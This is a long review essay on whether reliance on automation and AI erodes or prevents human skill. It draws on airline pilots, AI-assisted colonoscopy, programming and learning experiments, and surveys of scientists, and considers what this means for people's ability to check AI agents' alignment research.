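Ebbatson opens with an accident that shows how people can fail when they take over from automation, even after they spot the problem. The crew of an Airbus A321 chose to land by hand at East Midlands airport in fairly good weather. They forgot to select the mode that would have prompted them to descend, and the aircraft was soon slightly too high. They noticed the mistake and switched to basic instruments with enough distance left to recover. But the pilot could not hold a steady approach, let the speed fall too far and struck the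 runway with the aircraft's tail. Investigators named inadequate manual flying skill as a significant factor.

Some kinds of thinking may fade faster than others. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* compared eight airline pilots who were flying regularly with eight who had been away for 6 to 12 months and eight who had been away for 12 to 24 months. Knowledge of how the autopilot and flight management system work seemed to fade more than other knowledge. Collecting information, combining it and making estimates seemed to suffer more than predicting, planning and communicating. This ordering is tentative because each group had only eight pilots, and it doesn't fully match the 747 experiment, where planning the next step was a weak point. The pilots who had been away had also stopped flying altogether, which is different from flying with a machine's help.

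People may know that they have got worse without knowing by how much. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 American airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation or a prior briefing. An examiner marked each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, with 4 as the standard for an airline transport licence. Average marks ranged from under 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs. About four-fifths of the pilots agreed that their basic instrument skills had declined over time. Yet all of them agreed at least somewhat that they could fly a set of manoeuvres much like those in the test, and their answers did not correlate with their marks.

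Gillen found no difference between pilots of large aircraft, who make few landings, and pilots of smaller ones, who make many. This seems to contradict Haslbeck and Hoermann, but with only 12 pilots in one group and 18 in the other, he could easily have missed a difference. The mismatch between pilots' confidence and their marks is more worrying for alignment plans, because researchers who felt only a little rusty might go on signing safety assessments they could no longer check.

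### A fall in adenoma detection

Cockpit automation was already routine when these researchers began, so they could not measure the same pilots before and after it arrived. Doctors who perform colonoscopies started using AI much more recently, which has made a before-and-after comparison possible.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection systems analyse the live video and mark anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which the rate was 44.7 per cent with AI and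 36.7 per cent without.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, measured the unassisted rate before and after doctors began using AI. Four Polish clinics introduced AI at the end of 2021, and from then on doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others, depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

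These doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of unassisted examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

The rate fell at all four clinics, but by very different amounts. It fell by 12.1 percentage points at the clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7 per cent. Some of that drop may be regression to the mean, because a clinic that has just had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three. The rate for the five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. With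 so few doctors, this probably reflects particular people and clinics more than a difference between men and women, but it means that a handful of doctors accounted for much of the overall fall. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed (0.062 and 0.063), so the doctors may mainly have been missing less serious growths.

The clinics also became busier that winter. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which gave them room for other patients, and they performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier or more tired. Zhou adds that the researchers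 had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying, and that the patients in the two periods probably differed in ways the adjustments missed.

With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, still below their rate before AI arrived. A randomised trial of the same system found that it raised detection by about 20 per cent. An increase of that size on the new unassisted rate of 22.4 per cent would give 26.9 per cent, close to the observed figure. So the AI seems to have helped roughly as much as expected, but from a lower starting point. Either complacency or overcrowded clinics could have lowered the unassisted rate.

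Budzyń and colleagues question the results of the earlier trials, because if using AI makes doctors worse on the days they work without it, a trial that compares days with and without AI will overstate its benefit. Zhou replies that one would have to check whether the doctors in each trial's unassisted group had also been using AI. A laboratory could make the same error if it compares its researchers' work with and without an AI assistant after they have used it for months. The assistant could seem increasingly valuable only because the researchers were getting worse without it.

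Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might just have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who work with AI become less motivated and focused without it, which is a loss of effort more than of ability. In their letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose the term "skill reallocation". Doctors who expect the AI to spot polyps may shift their attention elsewhere, for instance to exposing the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this is unsafe only if clinics fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is off or wrong. But nobody measured whether the Polish doctors had improved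 at anything else. Replying to the letters, Budzyń and two of his co-authors described their study as a source of hypotheses that need testing in proper trials.

A patient examined without AI is no better off if the doctor has formed a bad habit than if the doctor has lost a skill. The difference matters for the remedy, though, because a habit might disappear soon after the AI is removed, whereas a lost skill has to be relearned.

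### Two studies without a decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp that looked 5 mm or larger.

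The six experienced doctors, who had each performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, found such polyps in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. AI significantly helped the less experienced group while they were using it, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before AI. Three of the six experienced doctors found polyps more often at the end than at the beginning, and three less often.

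The less experienced group's final rate of 36.3 per cent mostly reflects which doctors performed the examinations rather than a lasting improvement. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates performed only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last phase. If every doctor had kept their original rate, this uneven workload would still have brought the group to 35.8 per cent.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a single centre in Japan for three years. There were 53 of them, according to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Half of the examination rooms had AI and half did not. The researchers matched 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it, and tracked detection using a running total of the results, which makes gradual changes easier to see. In the rooms without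 AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25 per cent kept improving, while those who had started lower showed no significant change.

An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed this as the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors. It cautioned that the study covered only one centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system.

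| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 experienced | 53, no novices |
| Unassisted examinations | 795 before AI, 648 after it arrived | 1,753 before AI, 1,521 after its removal | 2,356 over three years |
| Were doctors still using AI at other times? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Measure | Examinations with an adenoma | Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Examinations with an adenoma |
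| Unassisted detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No significant change | Maintained or improved |

### Why the results may differ

Pedersen and colleagues, whose team included one of the researchers from the Polish study, think timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unassisted work was measured, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Perhaps AI lowers doctors' unassisted performance only while they use it routinely, and the effect wears off after they stop. An eye-tracking experiment suggests a possible mechanism: people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy video when AI was marking polyps. A doctor used to waiting for the markings might still search less thoroughly on days without them.

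But the Japanese doctors also used AI throughout, and their unassisted detection did not fall. Timing could therefore explain why the Polish result differs from the Norwegian one, but not why it differs from the Japanese one.

The Norwegian and Polish doctors may also have relied on the AI to different degrees. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used these systems. Early-career doctors often responded to every alert, while late-career doctors found the false alarms distracting and mostly stopped using the AI. In Norway, the experienced doctors had to switch the system on themselves, and they found no more polyps with it than without it. If it barely affected how they worked, taking it away would not have affected them much either. In Poland, the system came on automatically on its assigned days, which may have led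 to more reliance. But the Polish doctors were also mostly late in their careers, and the interviews suggest that such doctors would be the least likely to rely on AI. That makes such a large effect within three months harder to believe.

Detection rates can also change over time for reasons unrelated to deskilling. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Detection rose by 4 percentage points at hospitals that adopted AI and fell slightly at those that did not. Budzyń and colleagues had no clinics without AI to compare with, so their before-and-after study cannot separate this kind of drift from the effect of AI.

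Drift over time can also hide a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Japanese doctors could have improved through ordinary experience over the three years, which could have masked some deskilling. The same problem affects their own study. Their less experienced doctors did their final examinations an average of about 17 months after their first, and may have learned enough in that time to make up for any harm from the AI. Neither study had a comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI, so neither can show how good its doctors would have become without it.

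The Polish researchers counted laboratory-confirmed adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian researchers excluded polyps that doctors estimated to be under 5 mm. If AI had made doctors worse only at finding very small growths, the Polish study could have detected the decline but the Norwegian study could not. A decline limited to very small growths would also fit with the steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland.

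Even the adenoma detection rate may not capture the skill that matters most. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), which criticizes the Japanese study, points out that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the examinations without AI, with a rate of invasive cancer more than twice as high. The paper suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. These results are not evidence that the doctors' unassisted skill had faded, since they did better without AI on the most serious findings. But they show that a doctor can keep a healthy detection rate while missing more of the serious cases, so a stable rate does not prove that a skill is intact.

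The Norwegian study was also too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for finding a polyp after AI compared with before was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting rate of 28.3 per cent, that interval allows for anything from a fall to about 23 per cent to a rise to about 31 per cent. The largest fall in that range, about 5 percentage points, is nearly as large as the Polish one. Together, the studies give little support to the idea that a few months of AI use leaves experienced doctors with a large and lasting loss of skill at finding polyps. A smaller loss remains possible, as does one that lasts only while the AI is in use.

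### From flying and polyps to research

None of these researchers measured how well people judge research, so the relevance of their findings to alignment depends on how similar the tasks are. Judging research seems closer to the pilots' cognitive tasks than to steering an aircraft or spotting a polyp, because a reviewer has to keep track of where an argument stands, decide what evidence should come next and recognise when a measurement no longer reflects what it is meant to measure. The lagging altimeter is perhaps the closest parallel. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong without an alert from the warning system, but nearly a third did not look at a working instrument nearby. Similarly, a reviewer might remark on an odd result in an agent's report but never run the control experiment that would explain it.

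Researchers might do better than the pilots did because they have more time and can ask colleagues, while the copilot in the simulator had been told not to help. They could also do worse, because alignment research has no equivalent of the chart on which the pilots could find the correct heading. The pilots had also once learned to navigate by beacon to a standard that an examiner could test, whereas alignment researchers have no agreed standard of judgment to fall back on.

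The boundary between the two kinds of skill isn't sharp either. Expert pilots told Ebbatson that they rely on a refined mental model of how the aircraft will respond when they fly by hand, so even hand flying is partly cognitive. An experienced researcher who glances at a graph and feels that something is wrong may be recognizing a pattern quickly, which is closer to what a doctor does when looking for polyps. If so, different parts of research judgment could fade at different rates, and a researcher might still sense that something is wrong but lose the ability to work out what it is.

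The finding about recent practice in the hand-flying studies by Haslbeck and Hoermann and by Ebbatson would have the most direct consequences if it also applied to research judgment. Some versions of the alignment plan depend on people who learned to do research before the agents arrived. In that case, their long experience would be a poor guarantee of their present ability, and what they had done in recent months would matter more.

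The colonoscopy studies would be hard to repeat with AI researchers. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 examinations in each phase to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from 30 to 35 per cent. Clinics can collect that many in months, and a pathologist can check what the doctors found. An AI laboratory produces far fewer overall safety assessments, and it may not learn for years which were right.

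## Skills that learners never acquire

The pilots and doctors in those studies already had skills to lose. Someone who joins an alignment team today might leave the coding, transcript reading and failed experiments to agents from the first week, and never build those skills. This never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling. A clinic can compare experienced doctors' results before and after it adopts AI, but a beginner has no earlier record. Researchers have to compare beginners with similar people who learned without AI, so much of the evidence comes from randomised experiments on short tasks.

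### Performance and learning

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does a task while practising it, from learning, which is the change that remains after a delay and under new conditions. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews experiments on AI and skill and puts the distinction in symbols. Y is the work someone produces with AI. K₀ is their unassisted performance before a period of using it, K₁ is their unassisted performance afterwards, and what they have learned is

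ΔK = K₁ − K₀.

The quality of Y can rise while ΔK is zero or negative, and an employer who looks only at finished work sees only Y.

Practice often teaches less when it goes smoothly. People tend to learn more durably when they have to recall things for themselves, monitor their own work and correct their own mistakes. Psychologists call these challenges desirable difficulties. Learners who leave this effort to an AI assistant may therefore learn less.

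In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) compared nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students who practised with an unrestricted GPT-4 chatbot, with a version set up to give hints instead of solutions, or without AI. Students with the unrestricted chatbot scored 48 per cent higher on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam they took unaided. Bastani and colleagues think these students had used the chatbot as a "crutch".

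The students with the guided tutor scored 127 per cent higher in practice than those without AI, but Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that the tutor produced no detectable gain on the exam. As far as the exam could show, its users learned no more than their classmates without AI, although the result is often used as evidence that good design solves the problem.

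### Learning a new library

Programmers learning a new tool at work resemble alignment researchers more closely than schoolchildren do. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports on 52 programmers who learned Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Anthropic, which supported the research, describes them as mostly junior, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

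Shen and Tamkin gave participants up to 35 minutes to write two short programs. One was a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The researchers asked everyone to work as fast as they could and told them that a quiz would follow. The quiz, taken without AI, covered the concepts participants had just used.

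The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 per cent, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.01). The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17, but large either way. Participants without AI scored higher on average at every level of coding experience.

The AI group gained little speed in return, finishing about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The gain was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. However, everyone in the AI group completed both programs, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second.

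Some participants seem to have noticed what they hadn't learned. The AI group rated their learning lower than the other group rated theirs, and a few wrote afterwards that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. Unlike the pilots who overrated their flying, these people might have known not to approve someone else's Trio code.

### What errors teach

The gap between the groups was widest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain faults in code, and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the AI group encountered fewer errors. The median participant encountered one error in the AI group and three in the group without AI.

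Many of these errors were typing mistakes that taught programmers little, but others showed how Trio works. In this style of programming, calling a function without the keyword "await" doesn't run it. The call only creates an object that represents the function, and Python prints a warning. To fix the program, the programmer has to trace the warning back to the missing word, and so learns what "await" does and how to recognize when it is missing. Someone who pastes in correct code never sees the warning, so she gets no practice connecting it to its cause.

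Checking research also means working out the cause of a suspicious result. For example, a model may score too well because some of the test questions were in its training data. A researcher who once spent a week excited about such a score before finding the leak will probably look for one in an agent's results. A newcomer may know that leaks happen but not think of it when they see a high score.

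This explanation is plausible but untested. Shen and Tamkin did not vary how many errors people met, and they did not plan the comparison between question types in advance. Not all struggle is useful, either. In a pilot, participants lost time on Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so the researchers added syntax hints to the main experiment. If they are right about errors, a beginner in a research group could safely leave some frustrating work to AI, but someone would have to know which frustrating work helps beginners learn.

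### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | What the participants did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
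| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive reliance | Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeated AI debugging | Had the AI check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Weighted by the number of people, the three highest-scoring patterns average about 69 per cent, roughly level with the group that had no AI. The other three average about 33 per cent. The participants chose their own way of working, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more curious about Trio, so these averages do not show that AI does no harm to people who ask it to explain things. The groups are also tiny, and the 86 per cent comes from two people. Anthropic says the analysis does not establish that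 the patterns caused the scores.

Participants who typed out the AI's code by hand did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it in, so the popular remedy of simply slowing down may not help.

### When an agent does the work

Participants took the quiz minutes after the task, so the study did not measure how much either group would have known a month later. It also tested a chat assistant, while alignment researchers increasingly use agents that do the work themselves. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more because agents leave people less to do.

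In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some worked with an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt most of the code. The students then answered questions about their own code, such as what a piece of it was for or what would happen if it changed. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add features using only the restricted chatbot.

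The agent users built more accurate pages in less time, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions about their own code. They did slightly better at adding features, apparently because they started from better code, but they did worse after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version.

Students who knew more about web programming built better pages with the chatbot, but with the agent, beginners' pages were as accurate as experts'. The experts still understood their code better, but a supervisor could not have seen this difference from the finished pages.

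In the study by Balepur and colleagues, students who used the agent understood their own programs less well and said so, but they still preferred it because it was quick and easy. Newcomers to a laboratory would probably choose agents too if they could pick their own tools. The study had no group working entirely without AI, and Balepur and colleagues note that understanding one's own program is not the same as acquiring a general skill.

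### Giving up sooner

People may also learn less because they stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. In each, some participants worked on a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then lost access to it without warning for the last three. The others worked without AI throughout. Anyone could skip a problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

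In the first experiment, on fractions, the AI group solved 57 per cent of the final problems and the control group solved 74 per cent. The AI group also skipped more of them, 20 per cent against 11. But Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and AI had helped weaker participants in its group avoid exclusion. In the second experiment they screened everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap narrowed to 6 points (71 per cent against 77). That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was 13 points (76 per cent against 89), and the AI group skipped more questions.

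The loss in the second experiment was concentrated among the 61 per cent of AI users who said they had mostly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. The 37 people who had the AI but said they did not use it solved 89 per cent. Most of them had worked unaided, like the control group, so using AI cannot explain why they did 12 percentage points better. They were probably already more able or more determined, even though all the groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start. Similar self-selection could account for some of the difference between asking for hints and asking for answers, and for some of the spread among Shen and Tamkin's six patterns.

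These adults could already do simple fractions, so the experiments do not show anyone failing to acquire a skill. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the effect may have worn off within hours. Still, if instant answers make people quicker to give up on the next problem, a beginner who gets them all day will practise less. Debugging would suffer more than most work because it often consists of trying things that fail.

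Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested whether a larger point deduction for using help would protect learning. They had 124 adults solve logic puzzles worth one point each, using five clues to put six objects in order. During the middle 20 minutes, one group could give up 0.1 points to learn the position of an object, another could give up 0.18, and a third had no help. Everyone worked alone before and after.

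People bought about twice as many hints at the lower price, 6.7 on average against 3.3. From the first phase to the last, the group without help sped up by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the group with expensive help by 1.66 and the group with cheap help by 1.32. This order is consistent with easy help weakening learning, but the evidence is weak because the differences are significant only at a lenient threshold (one-sided p < 0.10). In the final phase the three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took longer, 112 seconds a puzzle against 92 for the group that had never had help. Cheap help therefore seems to have slowed learning without preventing it.

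Wu and colleagues found that, after controlling for starting ability, how often people asked for help did not predict how much they improved. The share of time they spent thinking before asking predicted improvement, although the 95 per cent interval for the effect (0.002 to 0.246) barely excluded zero. If this result holds up, a researcher could consult an AI many times a day and still learn, provided she thought about each problem first.

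### Practice over months and years

A laboratory has more reason to worry about lasting losses. Fan describes a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which 120 students studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or in the traditional way. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) used records from Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete for a rating, to follow 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025. The records do not show who used AI, so Yao inferred it from how people practised. Someone who submits AI-written solutions should succeed more often at the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem and make fewer quick corrections after a failure.

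Yao then separated finalists in two elite contests, which ban AI and supervise contestants in person, from the other users. Among the other users, those whose practice looked more AI-assisted after ChatGPT's release improved more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller (6 per cent of the average gain). Among the finalists there was no clear relationship. Of the finalists who took up competitive programming after AI coding tools appeared, those whose practice had shifted most towards apparent AI use tended to be in higher-scoring teams, although this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

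Yao interprets the results to mean that some people use AI in place of practice while others use it to practise better, and that the contests' qualifying rounds eliminate the first group. The data are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it. Finalists were more likely than other users to be excluded from the analysis for lack of recent practice, and when Yao relaxed that requirement, AI-like practice was associated with slower improvement among finalists too. The change in practice habits did not clearly coincide with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, and it was largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to supply a correct first attempt. The supposed signs of AI use may therefore partly reflect something else. Even if the estimate is correct, a loss of 6 per cent of the average gain is modest for years of practice.

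### Learners who gained

Some learners have become more skilled after training with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six newly trained doctors, three of whom had learned colonoscopy with an AI system that marked polyps on the screen. Each doctor then performed 1,000 examinations without AI. The AI-trained doctors found at least one adenoma in 35.5 per cent of examinations, compared with 30.3 per cent for those trained conventionally. The researchers suggest that frequent alerts during training taught the AI-trained doctors to inspect the bowel more thoroughly.

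This result is less firm than the 6,000 patients make it look, because the study compared only three doctors with three others. Six doctors can be divided into two such groups in 20 ways, so even if training made no difference, the three best would all fall into the AI-trained group one time in 20. The study also used past records and did not assign the trainees at random, so one group may have been more talented to begin with.

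Better-controlled evidence of gains comes from other fields. Fan describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026) with 211 participants. Those with access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others on a later unaided test, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mainly asked for explanations. Those who had the assistant write text for them lost their advantage when they no longer had access to the assistant. Fan also reviews a trial with 968 participants, in which those who practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and guided their attempts improved by almost one standard deviation.

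In most of these cases the learner still did the task. A trainee whose screen marks polyps still has to steer the camera and examine the bowel, and she finds out at once when she has overlooked something. Tsipursky offers a similar explanation for why customer-support agents in one study kept some of their improvement when their AI assistant was temporarily unavailable. The agents had been revising its suggested replies and seeing how customers reacted. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing such arrangements directly. It also fits the failures, since the students who did worst had been able to get finished answers.

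Learners may respond very differently to the same tool. Yao reports a three-month trial with patent lawyers in which the junior lawyers later did a task without AI. Those who had used AI earlier did no better on average than those who had not, but more of them did well and more did badly. AI seems to have sped up learning for some and replaced it for others.

### Who will be able to check the research

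None of these experiments measured whether people learned to judge research. The closest skill they tested was probably debugging, where Shen and Tamkin's AI users fell furthest behind. Some trainees did gain, which is a reason not to expect a whole generation of researchers who cannot check anything. It is more likely that only some newcomers will be able to check AI-written work well.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how this could affect the supply of reviewers. Suppose a field has 100 researchers who all learned the work without AI, and it grows by 30 per cent a year by hiring beginners. If nobody leaves, it will have about 286 researchers after four years, and only 35 per cent of them will have trained without AI. The field will have 193 capable reviewers if half of the newcomers learn to check research properly, and still 100 if none do. The number of good reviewers therefore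 need not fall, even if never-skilling is common. But AI agents could multiply the amount of research to check many times over in those four years, and about a third of the field would be unable to check it properly even if half of the newcomers learned how.

The laboratory would also have to work out which researchers had acquired the skills themselves. In Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), the information scientist Kevin Crowston describes people who perform well because they are "borrowing skills from the AI". Balepur and colleagues found that an agent made beginners' work look like experts', and Wu and colleagues found that people's results with help led to overestimates of how well they would do without it. A laboratory that chose members of its review panels based on work they had done with agents could easily choose the wrong people.

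Most of these experiments also don't cover what happens when the AI teaches something false. Liu and colleagues gave their assistant the correct solutions in advance, and every hint that Wu and colleagues sold was accurate. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses the term "mis-skilling" for learning distorted skills from wrong or biased AI output. A beginner who learned alignment from agents with a mistaken theory of how agents behave might pick up the theory along with the skills. She would then have trouble noticing when ten papers all assumed it.

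Experienced people are beginners too when they meet something new, so finishing the whole chain of agents within a few years, while people who trained without AI could still do most of the judging, would not necessarily avoid the problem. The same paper on clinical decisions observes that a doctor with long general experience may still lack a mental model of a particular kind of case, and many of the programmers who failed to learn Trio properly had been coding for seven years or more. If agents invent their own metrics and lines of research, as the plans expect, senior researchers will also have to learn those from scratch, and the quickest way will be to ask the agents.

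## What is known about researchers who work with AI

The experiments on AI and skill tested pilots, doctors, programmers and students. Much of the evidence about researchers comes instead from surveys, interviews, first-hand accounts and arguments about what is likely to happen. These sources show what researchers hand over to AI and what worries them about it, but they are weak evidence of whether anyone's judgment has changed, because people often misjudge their own abilities.

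### Illusions of understanding

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue that scientists who trust AI as they would a colleague may develop illusions of understanding, believing they understand more than they do.

People have an illusion of explanatory depth when they overestimate how well they can explain something. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it more highly, although they had no basis for doing so. Other experiments found that people who looked up explanations online mistook access to information for knowledge, and that students who answered test questions with AI overestimated what they knew.

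Suppose an agent builds a detector that predicts from a model's internal activity whether the model is about to deceive a user, and it is right 97 per cent of the time. After using the detector for months, the research group comes to feel that it understands how the model deceives. But the detector may be responding to something that merely accompanied deception in the test conversations, such as their length. Messeri and Crockett warn against using a model built for prediction as if it explained its subject. The group could ask a colleague who had built the detector when it would fail, but if an agent built it, perhaps nobody in the group could say. The scientist Wouter Mol (2026) writes in *How to be a scientist in the age of AI* that someone who gets an immediate answer has hardly thought about the question, and has probably asked the wrong one without realising it.

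The illusion of exploratory breadth affects whole fields. Scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. Similarly, when online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires about people's own behaviour, which are easy to put online, became more common than direct measures of behaviour. In an alignment group, agents would work fastest on questions with a numerical score. The group might produce 300 new results in a month while nobody found time to read odd transcripts slowly or argue about what the score meant. No one would have decided to drop that work, and the volume of results would make the research look thorough.

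Messeri and Crockett think the risk is low when a scientist has AI write code that she could have written herself, given enough time. She may lose that ability if she goes years without writing code. They also think expertise does not protect a field from narrowing, because skilled users have the same incentive to choose questions that AI makes quick to answer.

One participant in a grant-writing day for an AI safety project recalled that the lead researcher opened with ten ideas from ChatGPT and that people who suggested others were told the ideas were already settled. The final document was almost the same as the chatbot's first answer. The participant considered the ideas six years out of date, but the project won funding. This is the recollection of one person who opposes using AI for brainstorming, and a meeting without ChatGPT might also have produced dull ideas. The same person believes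 that colleagues' unaided writing has deteriorated within a year, which is harder to assess from an anecdote. The problems at the meeting don't require a loss of skill to explain them, because the people there could have come up with ideas but nobody wanted them to.

Some broader evidence links AI use to a narrower range of research. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites Hao and colleagues' (2026) analysis of 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 per cent fall in the range of topics studied. Bisht and colleagues also asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences, and the models gave similar answers. A laboratory that consults several companies' models might therefore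 gain less variety than it hopes.

The narrowing of topics is small, and AI may have attracted scientists who already worked on popular subjects with plenty of data. The analysis also doesn't show whether scientists noticed the narrowing, and any who did were not misled about it.

### Confidence and critical thinking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The largest groups worked in computing, the arts and media, office administration and business, so the results apply to scientists only indirectly. The participants described 936 tasks for which they had used AI, and said they had thought critically about 59 per cent of them, for instance by checking the output against another source. For each task, they also rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the AI could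 do it, that they could do it without AI, and that they could evaluate the result.

The more confident people were in the AI, the less often they reported thinking critically. Each extra point of confidence roughly halved the odds (coefficient −0.69; e^−0.69 ≈ 0.50), which would lower a 60 per cent chance to about 43 per cent. An extra point of confidence in their own ability raised the odds by about 30 per cent, and an extra point in evaluating the output raised them by about 36 per cent. General trust in AI made no significant difference once Lee and colleagues accounted for people's confidence in it on the particular task.

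Some of this may be sensible. A person who knows that an AI rarely makes spelling mistakes has little reason to check its spelling. Lee and colleagues did not record whether the AI's answers were correct, so they could not tell calibrated trust from complacency. They also caution that their analysis does not establish causation, and that some participants confused doing less work with thinking less critically, often when they were happy with the AI's answer.

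Lee and colleagues suggest that building workers' expertise, and the confidence that comes with it, might improve their critical thinking. But confidence can outlast skill, as it seems to have done among the airline pilots Gillen tested. A researcher who stays confident after losing skill might check an agent's work as often as before but catch fewer of its mistakes.

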